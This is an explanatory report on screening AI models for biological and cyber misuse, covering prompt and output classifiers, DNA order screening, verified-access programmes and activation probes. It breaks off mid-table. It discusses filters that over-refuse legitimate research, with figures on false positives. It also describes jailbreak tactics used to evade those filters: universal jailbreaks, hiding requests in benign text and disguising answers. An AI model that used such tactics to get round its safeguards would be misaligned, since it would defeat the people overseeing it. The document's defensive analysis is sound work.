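# Where to screen AI for biological and cyber misuse: prompts, generated answers, DNA orders and monitoring after release

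## From a request to physical or digital harm: the four points where screening can happen

Misuse screening automatically checks requests to AI models, the models' answers and orders for synthetic DNA to stop the few people who want to use them for serious harm. It mainly targets biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. In 2025 several AI developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Worry about computer attacks has grown since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In its safety document for the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company rated it as able, with the right tools, to find unknown security flaws and build attacks on many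 well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Screening can happen at four points between a request and the harm: prompt intake, after the request arrives but before the model answers; generation, while the model is producing the answer; synthesis ordering, when someone orders DNA from a manufacturer; and deployment monitoring, when the developer reviews what its users have done. The data available at each point mostly determines what a check can achieve there, and that data depends on how an answer or a piece of DNA is made.

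### How an answer reaches the user

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes how the serving software runs the whole prompt through the model to get the first token, then runs the model again for each later token until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Each new token depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it (*DeltaServe* (2026) gives the same account). So when the first word of an answer appears, the model has not yet generated the last one. Many current models also write out a long stretch of reasoning before the answer, and they produce that token by token too.

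Most chat products stream text for speed, sending each piece to the user as soon as it is generated. Operators of interactive services typically aim to deliver the first token within a few seconds and later tokens faster than people read. *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025) puts reading speed at around 250 tokens a minute, so later tokens would need to arrive at least every quarter of a second or so.

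Streaming makes an answer harder to check. OpenAI warns developers in its guide *Streaming API responses* that a partial answer is harder to judge than a complete one. The moderation scores OpenAI offers with a streamed answer arrive only once the answer is complete, when the user may already have read it. A developer can hold the text back until a check has finished, which makes the user wait, or check the text as it is generated and cut it off partway if it fails.

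### How DNA reaches a laboratory

A harmful answer about biology is only text, and someone still has to make the molecule. Many laboratories buy their DNA from a specialist manufacturer, or provider, much as they would order anything else online. A customer of Twist Bioscience, one such provider, uploads the sequence, gets an instant score for how easily the company can make it, receives a quote within 60 seconds and pays by credit card or purchase order. The company advertises that it processes gene fragments, which are short made-to-order stretches of DNA, in two to four business days before shipping. They are shipped dried, or frozen in solution, in small tubes or plates, according to Twist Bioscience's *FAQ*.

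A filter on a streamed answer works in fractions of a second, while a DNA provider has days to screen an order. In that time, a person can review a doubtful order and write to the customer before anything ships. According to the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (GEN, 2026), many of the largest providers already check both the sequence and the customer voluntarily. Its signatories want the US Congress to make these checks compulsory. Some laboratories make DNA in house with a benchtop synthesizer, so no provider receives an order to screen.

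### What developers fear

OpenAI's main scenario for biological misuse is a novice who pursues a known pathogen and keeps probing the model for help. The company worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of defence, because it expects such a person to need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps". It calls this a hypothesis. If it is right, a filter that catches most of the attempts is still useful, because it interrupts the help and gives the developer time to close the account.

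Someone who gets a good answer from a language model still needs hands-on skill, equipment and materials to make a weapon, and the evidence so far mostly fits this. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virology workflow. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not make the novices significantly more likely to succeed, though they got somewhat further through the tasks. The paper also cites a study of tasks done entirely at a computer, in which novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

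There is disagreement about how high that barrier remains. According to a later analysis in the same review, trials of this kind understate the risk, and the models in the 153-person trial are now well over a year old. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised laboratory-troubleshooting questions, virologists scored 22.1% within their own fields, and the best model in the original study scored 43.8%. Astra scored 57.8%, excluding the questions it refused. Although a written test does not reproduce laboratory work, knowing what went wrong and what to try next is clearly becoming less of a barrier.

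The path from a model's answer to harm is much shorter in cyber misuse than in biological misuse. A model can write working attack code, and a model working as an agent (one that can use tools and take actions) can also run it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, found in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that its members' safety policies converge on two concerns: AI that helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and AI that carries out a whole attack with no human involved.

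In OpenAI's own tests, its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and some standard research tools, then supervised only for safety and validation. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. Cyber attacks can also build up slowly, and one threat OpenAI lists is a user who combines individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation. Still, one missed answer can do far more harm in cyber misuse than in biology, and there is no equivalent of a DNA order that can be stopped before delivery.

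### What data exists at each point

When a prompt arrives, the developer has the request, the earlier conversation and whatever it knows about the account. The model has not yet answered, so a check can only predict from the question what the answer would reveal. It will do badly when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous answer, or when an alarming question would have led to a harmless one.

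During generation, the developer still has all of that, plus the answer so far and the model's activations, the internal numerical states from which the model computes each token. A separate Frontier Model Forum report on safeguards lists activations and written-out reasoning among the material that detection systems can use, along with requests, answers and a user's past behaviour. No outside party has this material unless the developer shares it.

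Synthesis orders go to a different company from the one that developed the AI model. *CRC-Screen* (2026), which proposes a new way of screening DNA orders, describes what that company receives as a sequence specification plus data about the customer. The UK government's science and technology department, DSIT, asks providers to collect the customer's name and address, a statement of purpose and at least one further item, such as a publication history or the name of the institution's biosafety officer (*UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, 2024). The provider compares the order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to disease or toxicity. This information doesn't show whether the customer asked an AI model for help, and the AI developer usually can't tell whether anyone placed an order.

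The last point is deployment monitoring. Answers are also generated in a deployed product, but here the term covers only review after the user has received the answer. This is closer to the "post-deployment monitoring" of the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) than to the "deployment-time monitoring" of Chan and colleagues, which includes classifiers on incoming queries and limits on how fast a user may send them. At this stage the developer can review many whole conversations from the same account, or from accounts that behave alike, and find patterns that no single exchange contains. The Frontier Model Forum values stored logs for that reason, but concedes that many users do not want a company to keep their conversations. The answers have already gone out by then, but the developer can still close an account or warn the authorities, and can learn where the earlier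 filters have gaps.

### Filters and trained refusals

Chatbots usually refuse requests for help with a weapon, in many cases without any filter being involved. Developers train the model itself to decline by showing it examples of good refusals or rewarding it for refusing. A misuse filter is a separate program around the model that blocks, reroutes or flags a request or an answer, regardless of how the model would respond. When OpenAI measures how well Astra resists manipulation, it switches off the production filters and attacks the model without them, so the scores reflect only trained refusals.

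Developers want both because each fails in different ways. Trained refusals add no delay and draw on the model's full understanding of the conversation. But further training on just a few dozen harmful examples can undo them, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on most forbidden questions in a field without having to be adapted to each one. OpenAI thinks some probably exist for any model of the current type, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

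A filter separate from the model gives an attacker a second safeguard to defeat, as long as the same trick does not fool both. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers (models that score whether text belongs to a category such as harmful). These safeguards do little for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because whoever runs it can leave out the filters and retrain the model not to refuse.

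### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most filters produce a score rather than a yes or no, and they flag anything that scores at or above a threshold the developer picks. A false positive is a harmless request, answer or order that the filter flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through.

The filter gives each item a score s and flags it if s is at or above a threshold t. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items with s ≥ t, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful items with s < t. Lowering t makes the filter miss less harm but block more legitimate work, and raising t does the opposite. Moving the threshold therefore can't reduce both error rates at once. That requires a better classifier, whose scores for harmful and harmless items overlap less.

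Tests of whole systems show the same tradeoff between stopping misuse and allowing harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests that got through was also lower, at 95.3% for Astra compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making one filter stricter, because the models differ and the figures count trained refusals as well as blocks.

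The comparison also changes with real traffic, because nearly everyone who asks about biology is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. At SecureBio's rates, the newer system stops about 17 more of the harmful requests and turns away about 37,000 more of the harmless ones. Requests in a test set differ from everyday ones, so the real count could be far lower, but the additional refusals would still fall mostly on harmless requests. Whether the newer system is worth using depends on how much harm the 17 could do and what happens to the 37,000. A short delay for a second check is a minor inconvenience, but a flat refusal in the middle of an experiment is much more disruptive, and some of those researchers will take their work to another model.

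Improving the classifier will not remove all of the overlap between the scores, because much of the knowledge in both fields is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A company that makes an inactivated flu vaccine has to grow large amounts of live flu virus before killing it, so its staff ask how to grow a virus well. Finding a software flaw is the first step both in attacking a program and in repairing it. If a vaccine worker and someone planning to hurt people send the same request, a classifier that uses only the text will give both the same score, so no threshold can separate them. To tell them apart, the developer needs to know something about who is asking.

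## Screening the request and checking who is asking

A classifier scores each request before the model receives it. Depending on the score, the system passes the request to the model, refuses it, sends it to a less capable model, or lets the model answer under stricter checks, such as an exchange classifier that evaluates the request and answer together.

The classifier usually reads far more than the last message. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable, its most capable line open to the general public. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they cover everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results, material from connected services and the model's saved memory. A student who asks for a summary of her lecture notes can therefore set off the filter if there is a virology paper in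 the same folder. This broad coverage makes sense because a request to explain the fourth step of a protocol means little without the protocol.

A classifier that screens requests runs before the model has answered, and a request's wording may hide the user's purpose. Sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

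Developers can use what they know about an account to decide which requests to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different answers. Verified access loosens the filters for users whose identity and work the developer has checked.

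### Rerouting instead of refusing

Anthropic usually responds to a flagged request with fallback, which means a less capable model answers instead. In the Claude apps, the system reruns the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the reply with that model's name. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, which can set off the filter again because the flagged request is still part of the conversation. If the user has turned fallback off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. Companies that connect their own software to the models have to set up fallback themselves. Anthropic blocks a few kinds of request without fallback, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

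A developer might reroute requests that are almost certainly harmless because a rare harmful one could do far more harm than rerouting a legitimate one. Let p be the probability that a request with a given score is harmful, H the expected harm that rerouting a harmful request would prevent, and C the harm that rerouting would do to a legitimate user. Rerouting is worthwhile when pH > (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p > C/(C + H). If H is a million times C, the developer should reroute any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

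Fallback lowers C because the user still gets an answer, and it lowers H because an attacker does too. The lower C seems to justify a broader filter than outright refusal would, but only the help that the stronger model would have added counts towards H. Fallback therefore protects against misuse only while the second model is clearly worse at the dangerous tasks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, the fallback model when Fable launched, lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

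That gap can close quickly. Anthropic offers the model underlying Fable to vetted users under the name Mythos, with looser filters. In a protein-design test reported on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%, and the previous Mythos model scored 79.1%. If Fable sent dangerous design requests to Opus 5.5, most of the protection would have to come from Opus 5.5's own filters. In early December 2026, Fable still sent flagged biology requests to the older Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to the even older Opus 4.8. The narrowing gap is a plausible reason, though Anthropic does not give one.

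Anthropic also charges for some requests that its filters stop before the model has written anything. The charge applies to requests about biology, AI development and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters by making each failed attempt cost money. Legitimate biologists also pay when the filters stop their requests. Anthropic defends the charge by saying that these categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber requests stopped at the same stage.

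### Claude Fable 5's biology filter

Fable 5 is the clearest public case of a developer setting an intake filter very broadly and then narrowing it. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 and rerouted almost every biology question. With earlier models, the company had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research outside the narrow selection, and because the models had become better at real scientific work.

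One test used adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls far short of showing that the models could design a dangerous virus. It does show that they are useful for a kind of work that a list of forbidden weapons questions would not cover.

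Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter. It estimated that this would have delayed general release by weeks or months, and most users do not ask about biology. In early data, filters of all kinds triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. But the burden was uneven, since a programmer might go for weeks without a biology fallback while a geneticist would have met one with nearly every question.

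On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower filter. The filter is a classifier trained on data produced from a "constitution", the company's name for its written rules on what to block and what to allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Users could ask Fable to interpret laboratory results, discuss symptoms or teach them biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks.

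Fable still rerouted requests that Anthropic considered dual use, including those on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the company said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported this limit alongside the 85% figure, although the article's headline claim was that Anthropic had reopened biology on its top model. That claim was fair for a patient or a schoolteacher, but a virologist would have noticed little difference.

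The filter also still catches some plainly harmless questions on purpose. Anthropic places biology requests on a scale from clearly benign through dual use to clearly harmful, and it draws the line a little before dual use begins. The company calls the band of very likely benign requests caught this way the safety margin. The margin is useful because classifiers make mistakes near the line, and a disguised request will tend to score lower than an honest one. At launch the margin included most of ordinary biology, and the August revision shrank it.

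### What the 85% measures

The 85% figure measures the drop in interruptions. It doesn't show whether the new filter misses more harmful requests than the old one, because those requests are too small a share of the total to affect it much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter rerouted 100,000 biology requests a month, 50 of them from people planning harm, and that the new one reroutes about 15,000. Fallbacks fall by 85% if the new filter catches all 50 and by 85.04% if it catches only 10.

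Fallbacks can drop because the classifier has improved, which need not let more harm through, or because the developer has raised the threshold, which does. Narrower rules carry a risk between these two, because each exemption for a harmless use gives attackers another use to imitate. Anthropic credits the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones, but it also rewrote the rules and has not published how much each change contributed. It checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the August announcement gives no rate for that check, before or after the change.

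Anthropic has also described the 85% drop in two ways. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks. About a month later, in *Made with Fable 5.1*, it referred to fallbacks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two numbers could be nearly the same if most fallbacks came from such requests, which is likely on a product with a general audience. But the later wording is safer to rely on, and it gives no reason to expect an 85% drop for a research laboratory.

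Testing for missed harm requires a different experiment. A developer can run the same known harmful requests through the old and new filters and compare how many get through, or it can pay skilled people to attack the new filter. In June, Anthropic reported attack tests of Fable's cyber filters. An outside bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief initial attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. These results are for a different filter and provide little evidence about biology after August, but this is the kind of evidence needed alongside the 85% figure.

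### Changes since August

Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since the revision, and professional biology was still largely unavailable on both in early December. On 27 August the company introduced a discounted plan for scientists, open to verified principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions. Anthropic said at the time that even these scientists would have access only up to Opus for biology and chemistry. A verified professor could therefore get the lower price and still have Fable reroute her research questions.

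Fable 5.1 followed in September with the same arrangement for life-science research but changed cyber filters. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than before. Anthropic attributed part of the drop to a new policy that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, so better classification does not account for all of it.

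In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic continued to separate a public model with strong biology and cyber filters from a version for approved organisations. In early December, the help page still gave 6 August as the date of the last change to the biology classifier. It listed virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the subjects likely to cause a fallback, and advised against using Fable for professional biology.

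Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance in other technical work, because Anthropic ran Fable with its filters on and, for some tests, also published the score of the less restricted Mythos. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming by AI agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic. The small difference on the science test suggests that those tasks rarely triggered the filters. It doesn't show how much performance a virologist would lose, because her requests are the most likely to trigger a fallback.

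### Verified access for security work

Anthropic began verified access with a small group. In April 2026 it gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. It separately offered vetted security professionals looser filters on weaker models. In October it reorganised and widened this second scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, which denies defenders capabilities they need.

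The programme has three tiers. The details below come from Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December. A red team attacks an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses, and a penetration test is one such attack.

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
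| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools and exploits | Organisations only, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques | Organisations only, up to 25 users | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation provides its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also asks for evidence of competence. An established testing firm can offer an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates and a redacted example of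 recent work. A company's own red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent source, and a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

These checks establish who the users are and whether they do security work for a living, but not what they will do with a particular answer. A tester with real certificates can attack a system without permission, and someone else can steal the tester's account. Anthropic appears to take account theft seriously, because many of its conditions concern the account. Organisations must attest that staff log in with more than a password and that they replace API keys, the codes that let software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, even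 the lowest tier will require a login method that resists phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks and organisation-controlled devices. An attestation is the applicant's own statement, which is weaker than an inspection.

Approval loosens the cyber filters but does not remove them. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The filters still block some permitted work by mistake. Users must let Anthropic retain their data, with some exceptions, and the company can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

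Anthropic also tries to stop approved users from passing on their access. By default, a firm may use the model only on its own code and systems. To use it for clients, the firm needs separate approval for each service or product, and the clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Products that would let customers write their own prompts are not yet eligible. Without these limits, an approved company could resell the loosened model to people Anthropic had never checked.

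### Verified access for biology

The Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biologists. In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry filters removed and the cyber filters still on. In September it described a more cautious arrangement, in which approved life scientists would use Mythos 5.1 with biology filters loosened to suit professional research and development, and with all other safeguards in place. It enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and at that point only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1. By early December life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

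OpenAI loosens its filters for specific institutions and the research they have described. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before admitting them. Its terms for trusted biology access limit each customer to the research described in its approved application. Many kinds of work can qualify, including vaccine development, public health, biological data analysis and supervised teaching.

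This arrangement gives a classifier more specific information than a general label of "trusted". If a laboratory has approval to develop diagnostic tests and its account starts asking how to grow large amounts of a pathogen, the developer can compare the request with the application. This comparison provides little scrutiny if the institution described its work broadly. But research often takes unexpected turns, so an institution that describes its work narrowly may have to reapply.

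### The cost to people outside the programmes

Verification works best against the threat that worries OpenAI most in biology, a novice who needs repeated help. Such a person usually has no laboratory, no biosafety officer and no institution to sign an application. Verification is much less effective against states. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can apply through a real laboratory with real scientists, and every document it submits may be genuine.

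Under the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic considers the laws an organisation operates under, the risk that someone diverts the capabilities, and the risk that someone compels the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible tests of risk, but an applicant can do little to pass them. An honest security firm may be refused because its government can demand access.

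Good credentials don't always secure access. An independent penetration tester can get Defense Access within days, but individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, however strong their record. A new testing firm may have to wait until it has been in business for a year. In biology, someone at a small company without an OpenAI service agreement isn't eligible for OpenAI's special access programme. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

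Researchers rerouted to Opus 5 sometimes lose a substantial advantage. In one set of laboratory tests across 12 targets, nearly half of the proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to a chosen target did so. Anthropic puts the usual rate in the field at 10–15%. Designing such proteins is an early step in developing many drugs. Rerouted researchers keep some of the advantage because Opus 5 can still do some of the work, but the better Opus 5 is at it, the less protection rerouting provides.

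The developers' case depends on H in the earlier formula being large. Anthropic's assessments indicate that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and the company says the result could be catastrophic. If both claims are right, a filter that slows down thousands of researchers can be worth having even if it stops very few attackers. The claim that the help is unavailable elsewhere is weaker, because it depends on what other developers release and how well they filter it. It can stop being true without any change to Fable. An attacker could then use another model, while researchers who rely on Fable would still have their questions rerouted.

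Some measures can reduce the burden on legitimate users without giving everyone the stronger model. Anthropic lets rejected cyber applicants reapply after seven days, and it gives those who qualify for a lower tier that access while it reviews the rest of their application. It also asks users to report harmless requests that its filters block, and uses the reports to narrow the filters. So far, these measures do little for an independent virologist. Her questions are dual use by Anthropic's definition, so the filter is meant to reroute them.

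## Screening the answer while it is being generated

Once the model begins to answer, a classifier can check the answer itself instead of predicting from the question what the model will reveal. But it has to score the answer before it is complete, often while the user is already reading it.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published its first system of this kind, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. Its training data came from a constitution, a set of written rules like those the company later used for Fable's biology filter. Under these rules Claude should help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts most tightly. Claude models wrote examples of requests that the rules allowed and requests that they prohibited. The developers then varied the examples by translating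 them and rewriting them in the form of known jailbreaks. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used an early version of this data with about 70,000 prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons.

Synthetic examples are useful because real requests for help with a weapon are too rare for any company to collect enough to train a classifier. But a classifier trained on synthetic examples learns from a model's predictions of what attackers write, so its developers also have to test it against people who are trying to get past it.

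Anthropic deployed two screening classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that surveys how the large developers screen their traffic. The input classifier read the prompt, and the output classifier read only the answer, as it streamed.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the results for this first version. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. Participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak. Screening increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

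### Scoring the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through benign text so that the input classifier missed it, or they could have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt.

Such tricks make a model's answers worse, because it has to decode the question or disguise the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the drop in accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of them correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack of this type and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

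Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first and then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it. Each time, the classifier uses the whole conversation as context. The serving software stores its computation on earlier text, so the classifier doesn't have to repeat it for every batch.

Anthropic didn't have to train a new classifier to screen answers during generation. Its existing input classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well when given the answer along with the prompt. But an even smaller model had screened the answers before, and replacing it with a Haiku-sized one raised the cost of screening by 50%.

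### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

To reduce computation, Anthropic adopted a cascade in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. A false positive at the first stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold very low.

In Anthropic's version, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. If running the large classifier once takes 1 unit of compute, screening 100 exchanges takes about 33 units at the first stage and 10 at the second, compared with 100 units if the large classifier screens them all. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer and better-engineered second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for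 the cascade and the other changes.

A cascade fails if an attacker can get a harmful exchange past the small classifier, because the large one never receives it. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in 2025, when they had tested two-stage filters only on recorded attacks, not against people adapting to them. Anthropic set the first threshold so that the vast majority of attacks from its earlier tests would reach the second stage. This gives more assurance about known attacks than about new ones.

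The first stage still accounted for 77% of the bill because it ran on everything. Any further saving had to come from there.

### The linear probe

The first stage takes the least compute when it screens the main model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every token, and the model has to compute them anyway to produce its answer. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example. They describe it as having 46 layers with 4,096 numbers in each, or about 188,000 numbers per token.

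An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

zᵢ = w · aᵢ + b

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−zᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the list of activations at token i, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The second line converts the score zᵢ, which can be any number, into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful given everything up to that token. Training adjusts only w and b, not the main model.

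A single weighted sum can work because the main model has already processed the text. Its activations at any token depend on the prompt and all the text before that token, so a probe on the answer also uses information from the question without processing it separately. The probe also takes far less compute than a separate classifier. In the Gemma example, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a classifier with 4 billion parameters.

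Scores at single tokens jump around, and one odd token could cut off a harmless answer. In training, the researchers therefore averaged each score with those of the 15 tokens before it:

z̄ᵢ = (zᵢ + zᵢ₋₁ + … + zᵢ₋₁₅) / 16

This is called logit smoothing (a logit is a raw score, such as zᵢ, before it is converted into a probability). With smoothing, the probe gives a high score only if the evidence of harm persists over a run of tokens. The live version replaced the window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because the software then has to store only one number between tokens.

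The other change deals with a mismatch between the training labels, which mark a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, and the probe, which has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraphs and only one goes on to give a weapons protocol. The shared opening would be labeled harmful in one and harmless in the other, and if every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score it at about one half.

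The solution was to weight the tokens. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, and for an exchange with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) the loss is

L = Σᵢ cᵢ · ℓ(y, p̄ᵢ), with cᵢ = e^(z̄ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(z̄ⱼ/T)

In this formula, p̄ᵢ is the probability calculated from the smoothed score, and ℓ is the standard penalty for a wrong probability, which is −log p̄ᵢ if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − p̄ᵢ) if it is harmless. The weights cᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the tokens with the highest scores. They are calculated with a softmax function, hence the name "softmax-weighted loss". The temperature T controls how unequal the weights are. A very small T puts almost all the weight on the highest-scoring token, while a very large T weights all tokens almost equally. Anthropic's researchers used T = 1.

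In an exchange with four smoothed scores of −3, −3, −2 and 3, the last token gets about 99% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only about 0.08, because the low scores on the earlier tokens get so little weight. If it is harmless, the high last score is a false alarm and the loss is about 3.0, so training pushes that score down hard. This weighting suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

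The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the probe used activations from every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks got through, and more did when it used fewer layers. The probe outperformed the small first-stage text classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a good reason not to let a probe refuse requests without a second check.

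### Combining a probe with a text classifier

A second classifier adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first. Cunningham and colleagues tested for this overlap by comparing how different classifiers ranked the recorded attacks from least to most harmful. Two text classifiers of different sizes ranked them more similarly than the probe and a text classifier did. The probe was trained on much the same examples, so the difference probably comes from its input. Averaging the probe's score with the larger text classifier's let fewer attacks through than using either alone or combining the two text classifiers.

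They chose the best mix using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so the benefit doesn't depend on tuning the weights precisely.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange. The decision then depends on a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier.

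There is disagreement over whether probes are harder to fool than text classifiers. Anthropic argues that they are, because an attacker who can trick a model into writing something still can't easily control its internal states. But the company's 2025 research raised the possibility that a probe might hold up worse than a separate classifier against someone who targets it directly, because the probe is part of the model under attack. Recorded attacks can't settle this, because the people who wrote them were attacking other systems.

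### The four versions compared

Anthropic paid outside testers, up to $35,000 in the later rounds, to attack each version as it was developed. They had to find a jailbreak that got detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

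| System | Cost of screening (first design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
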